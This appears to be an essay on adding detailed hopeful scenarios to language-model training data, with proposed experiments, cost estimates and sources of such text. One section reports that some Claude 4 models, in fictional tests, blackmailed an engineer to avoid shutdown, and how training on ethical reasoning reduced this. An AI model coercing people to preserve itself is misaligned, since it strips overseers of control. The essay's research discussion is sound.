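Researchers could start from one base model and make four copies. Each copy would get the same amount of extra text, but the text would be detailed good scenarios for the first, vague good scenarios for the second, detailed bad scenarios for the third and unrelated articles for the fourth. All four would then have the same post-training and write matched pairs of good and bad scenarios, and raters would count the concrete causal steps in each. The results might look like these invented figures:

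| Added text | Steps in bad scenarios | Steps in good scenarios | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.67 |
| Vague good scenarios | 5.9 | 3.5 | 1.69 |
| Detailed bad scenarios | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.67 |
| Detailed good scenarios | 6.1 | 5.2 | 1.17 |

Here, training on detailed bad scenarios makes everything the model writes more detailed but doesn't change the imbalance between bad and good scenarios. Only training on detailed good scenarios reduces it. This would suggest that the model had lacked examples of how things go right. If the detailed bad scenarios had reduced the imbalance just as much, the model would have learned a general habit of writing in more detail, and the hopeful content wouldn't matter.

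A ratio of 1.17 would be no improvement if it came from 4.2 steps in bad scenarios and 3.6 in good ones, because the training would only have made the bad scenarios less detailed.

The added text must not cover the topics used in the test. For example, a model trained on text about flood walls and bridges should be tested on scenarios about vaccination and schools. The model should also be larger than those Tice and colleagues used, since a model of 6.9 billion parameters may struggle to write any coherent 600-word scenario.

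Tice and colleagues put the cost of a full training run at about $35,000, and adding text only at the end costs a small fraction of that. Getting the text is harder than paying for the training. Their late-stage version used about 500 million tokens of added documents, equivalent to more than 600,000 scenarios of 600 words each. People can't write that many, and if language models write them, any vagueness in how the models describe good outcomes will pass into the training text.

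### Stories, reasons and training on the test

Anthropic's work on its own models suggests what kind of text to add. In fictional test situations, some Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the situation had a name other than Claude.

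They therefore trained models on discussions of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Claude and its base models had written both. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories showed an AI handling an ordinary but difficult conversation and described its thoughts and reasons.

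This seems to conflict with another finding from Tice and colleagues, that hopeful fiction worked much less well than their documents about specific dilemmas. One of their story collections put a kind AI companion into old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply its lessons to high-stakes situations. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explained the characters' reasons. But Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which feature of the stories mattered, and that any stories about kind AIs might have been enough.

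Anthropic also tried training on cases like the test. It made about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, but training on them reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

That solved the problem on the test, but these models showed no matching improvement in separate automated audits covering a wider range of behaviour. A much smaller set of conversations, with just 3 million tokens, showed an assistant giving careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. It matched the larger set on the test and produced the best overall result in the audit.

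The same thing could happen with hopeful scenarios. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on stories of success that score highly for causal steps, named actors and obstacles. The model might learn to repeat one plot, in which a council votes, one district objects, and an exemption for poorer households wins it over. Its score would rise, but a hospital manager who asked how to shorten waiting times might still get a vague answer such as "better coordination between departments".

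To catch this, the developer should make some tests very different from the training text. Specialists could ask the model for business plans, project reviews or advice, then judge whether it explains how each improvement would come about. The training text could also be made less like the test by including, for example, conversations in which a planner brings a vague goal and the assistant works out who would have to agree, what they would lose and what the planner could offer them. If training on such conversations also made 600-word scenarios more detailed, the model would probably have learned more than a format.

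Revision may help produce more detailed good scenarios for training. In Anthropic's advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19% instead of about 1%. A model whose first drafts of good scenarios lack detail might likewise produce usable training text if it revised them to include what each step required and who opposed it. People would still need to check a sample.

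### Where hopeful text could come from

Several organisations are already trying to produce more hopeful writing, mainly for human readers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, warnings of dystopia are plentiful but positive visions are "in short supply". The institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, has run a worldbuilding competition and a screenwriting contest. It also lists a course that teaches people to work backwards from a desirable 2035. Its August 2025 website, *Tomorrow's AI*, presents 13 scenarios, some good and some bad.

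In one of the competition's imagined worlds, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another, digital nations have no territory, according to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. The winning script in the screenwriting contest is about a murder that shakes a town where AI serves every resident equally. That plot fits Orwell's view that happiness needs a contrast, but a crime story may not explain how the town came to have such an AI.

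The amount of text is also small. Even if all 13 scenarios in *Tomorrow's AI* were positive and ran to 5,000 words each, they would total fewer than 100,000 tokens, about 3% of Anthropic's small set of advice conversations. The scenarios would be more useful as examples for a model to imitate when it writes training text, or as a held-out test set.

Existing visions may also have the very fault that developers would want to correct. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, surveys ideas about life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It sorts them into five overlapping groups:

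- abundance and better negotiation make cooperation pay
- communities pursue different ways of life and people can leave them
- humanity delays permanent choices until it understands more
- people accept a limited share of the universe in a deal with far more powerful AIs
- AI works out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed

According to the post, these visions "tend to lack a theory of transition". They describe a good future but not the dangerous years before it, when AI is advancing quickly and nobody has settled who holds power. Training data made up of them would contain many attractive outcomes but few accounts of how to reach them.

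The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tries to fill in that middle. It is a recommendation, unlike the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. The project says it worked out the plan step by step. A training set would need hopeful text like this, although one plan by one group can't supply much variety.

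Good scenarios may be easier to write in detail for subjects with detailed records of success, such as flood defences and vaccination. Panda and Reddie call for writing on how to wind down a war, which would add another such subject.

People may not yet know how life after AGI could go well. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* gives one organiser's view that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected. If that is right, training a model to describe such a path in confident detail would teach it to make one up. Training texts on this subject should therefore mark which steps are known to work and which are guesses.

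### Whose idea of a good life

A developer that adds hopeful scenarios to the training data has to decide what counts as hopeful. Readers of a small set of commissioned stories can see that choice and argue with it. Once a model is trained on the stories, the choice could affect millions of answers, and a planner who asks for "a good future" won't know why so many of them feature dense housing or large gardens.

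*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, compares AI safety work to psychology when it studied only mental illness. The paper argues that preventing harm is necessary, but that a wide range of safe behaviour isn't especially good for anyone. It urges developers to aim for human flourishing as well, which can include health, purpose, character and close relationships. One method it proposes is adding suitable text to the training data.

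This argument is about how AI should treat people, but it also applies to scenarios. A model that has learned only what to avoid may not be able to write much about what to aim for.

They also recognise the danger of paternalism, since a system meant to help people flourish could contain hidden value judgements and push everyone towards a narrow set of aims. They argue that users and communities should choose the goals. For example, a person might authorise a system to hold them to their own long-term plans, but the developer shouldn't set those plans.

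This answer works better for a conversation than for training data. A city can tell a model what its residents want, but the training text influences how the model fills in whatever the city leaves out. Developers can't avoid the problem by adding nothing, because the existing text already favours some ways of living over others.

Developers could collect descriptions of good futures from groups that disagree, and include their objections. Anthropic did something similar when it asked for documents about its constitution in a range of tones, some neutral or critical. A training set could pair a story about a car-free city centre with accounts from a shopkeeper who lost customers and a disabled resident who can no longer park near home.

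Another approach is to train the model on many different good futures, always explaining how people reached them. A model might then learn how people finance a project or win a vote without learning that one kind of city is best. To check, the developer could ask the model for 100 good futures before the training and 100 after, and sort them by the way of life they describe. If the number of ways of life fell from 12 to four, the training would have narrowed the model's idea of a good life, even if each scenario had become more detailed.

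The map of positive visions adds that past utopias often look dystopian to later readers. That is a reason to vary the added scenarios and to revise them. However, a model already in use will keep the values of its training text until its developer retrains it.

### Whether a hopeful model would understate danger

A model that has read thousands of successes might treat success as normal. In the documents Tice and colleagues added, AIs faced temptation and made the right choice. These documents may help an assistant behave well, but they might also lead it to write weaker warnings about AI, because the AI behaved well in most of the examples it learned from. The researchers did not measure whether this happens.

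The results suggest that developers needn't remove grim text to get the benefit. Good documents worked nearly as well with unfiltered text (a score of 9% after post-training) as with filtered text (7%). Developers could therefore keep accident reports and histories of war in the training data, and add more accounts of how people prevented or survived such events.

The good documents also typically described the harmful action and explained why the AI rejected it. A hopeful scenario about the river city could likewise teach the danger along with the response, by stating what would happen if the national grant fell through and how close the council came to abandoning the wall.

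A developer can also test whether the model understates danger before releasing it. The developer could ask copies trained with and without the added text how likely various events were, half of them good and half bad, using events whose outcomes are known but that neither copy could have read about. If 30% of the bad events happened, and the average estimate for them was 31% without the added text and 20% with it, the training would have made the model too optimistic. Specialists could also read the model's failure scenarios and list the hazards it left out.

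If the model did worse on either test, more detailed success scenarios would not be worth the loss to an office that relies on it for warnings. The developer could add an equal number of detailed failure scenarios to the training data and test again. It could also leave the model unchanged and let planners ask for better success scenarios in their prompts, where they can see the instruction and remove it.
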